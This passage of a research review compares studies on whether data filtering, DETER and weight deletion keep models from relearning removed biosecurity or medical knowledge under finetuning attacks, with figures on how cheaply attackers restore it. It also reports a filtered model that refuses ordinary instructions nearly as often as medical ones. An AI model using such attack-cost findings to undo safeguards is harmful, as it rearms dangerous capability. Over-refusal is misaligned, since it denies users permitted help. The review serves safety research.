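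They finetuned the strictly filtered and unfiltered models on biosecurity questions for 293 updates, with three random seeds. The table gives accuracy (%) on the training questions and on new ones.

| Model | Training questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, in a form that learns faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, in a form that learns more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

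Rewriting the filtered model let it catch up on the training questions, and rewriting the unfiltered one made it about as slow to learn as the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may contribute little or nothing to resistance, but their results don't fully support this. On new questions, which are a better test of knowledge, the faster version of the filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered model, although that gap is uncertain because there were only three seeds. The attack was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study. The experiment does show that an attacker can speed up relearning with little effort, so the original figures probably overstate how long the protection lasts.

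Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also tested filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights and measured how much finetuning on medical papers each one needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Undoing the filtering of whole documents, the method used in Deep Ignorance, took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, which removes knowledge after pretraining. If the filter instead replaced individual medical words with a placeholder, undoing it took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU.

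In the same study, Rathi and Radford trained the document-filtered model to refuse medical questions, but it refused ordinary instructions almost as often. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary instructions.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found document filtering even easier to undo. Its filtered model of about a billion weights caught up with the unfiltered one after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of one book and too little to cover much of medicine. The model probably adapted to the style of medical papers more than it learned their content, so this measure likely underestimates how much training it takes to restore knowledge.

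Their own method, DETER, also uses the documents that the filter removes. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it adds one step that makes the model worse at predicting the most strongly medical of these documents. The model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. General ability barely changed, though performance on biology questions fell slightly more than with filtering. DETER's advantage over filtering grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the method is only a month old and the search found no outside tests of it.

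A developer could also let the model learn the unwanted knowledge but confine it to a group of weights, then delete those weights before release. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that undoing the deletion took as many finetuning steps as undoing strict data filtering. The developer could keep the complete model for trusted users and release only the reduced one.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, as did some of the Deep Ignorance team, so the two studies are not entirely independent. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting them but barely affected predictions for other proteins. Finetuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, but less than $80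 even for the largest, which has 3 billion weights.

That attack took few resources partly because the missing sequences are public. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the models got worse mostly at those families, so related data did not easily make up for the missing sequences. Protection from filtering may therefore last longest where the missing data is hard to obtain.
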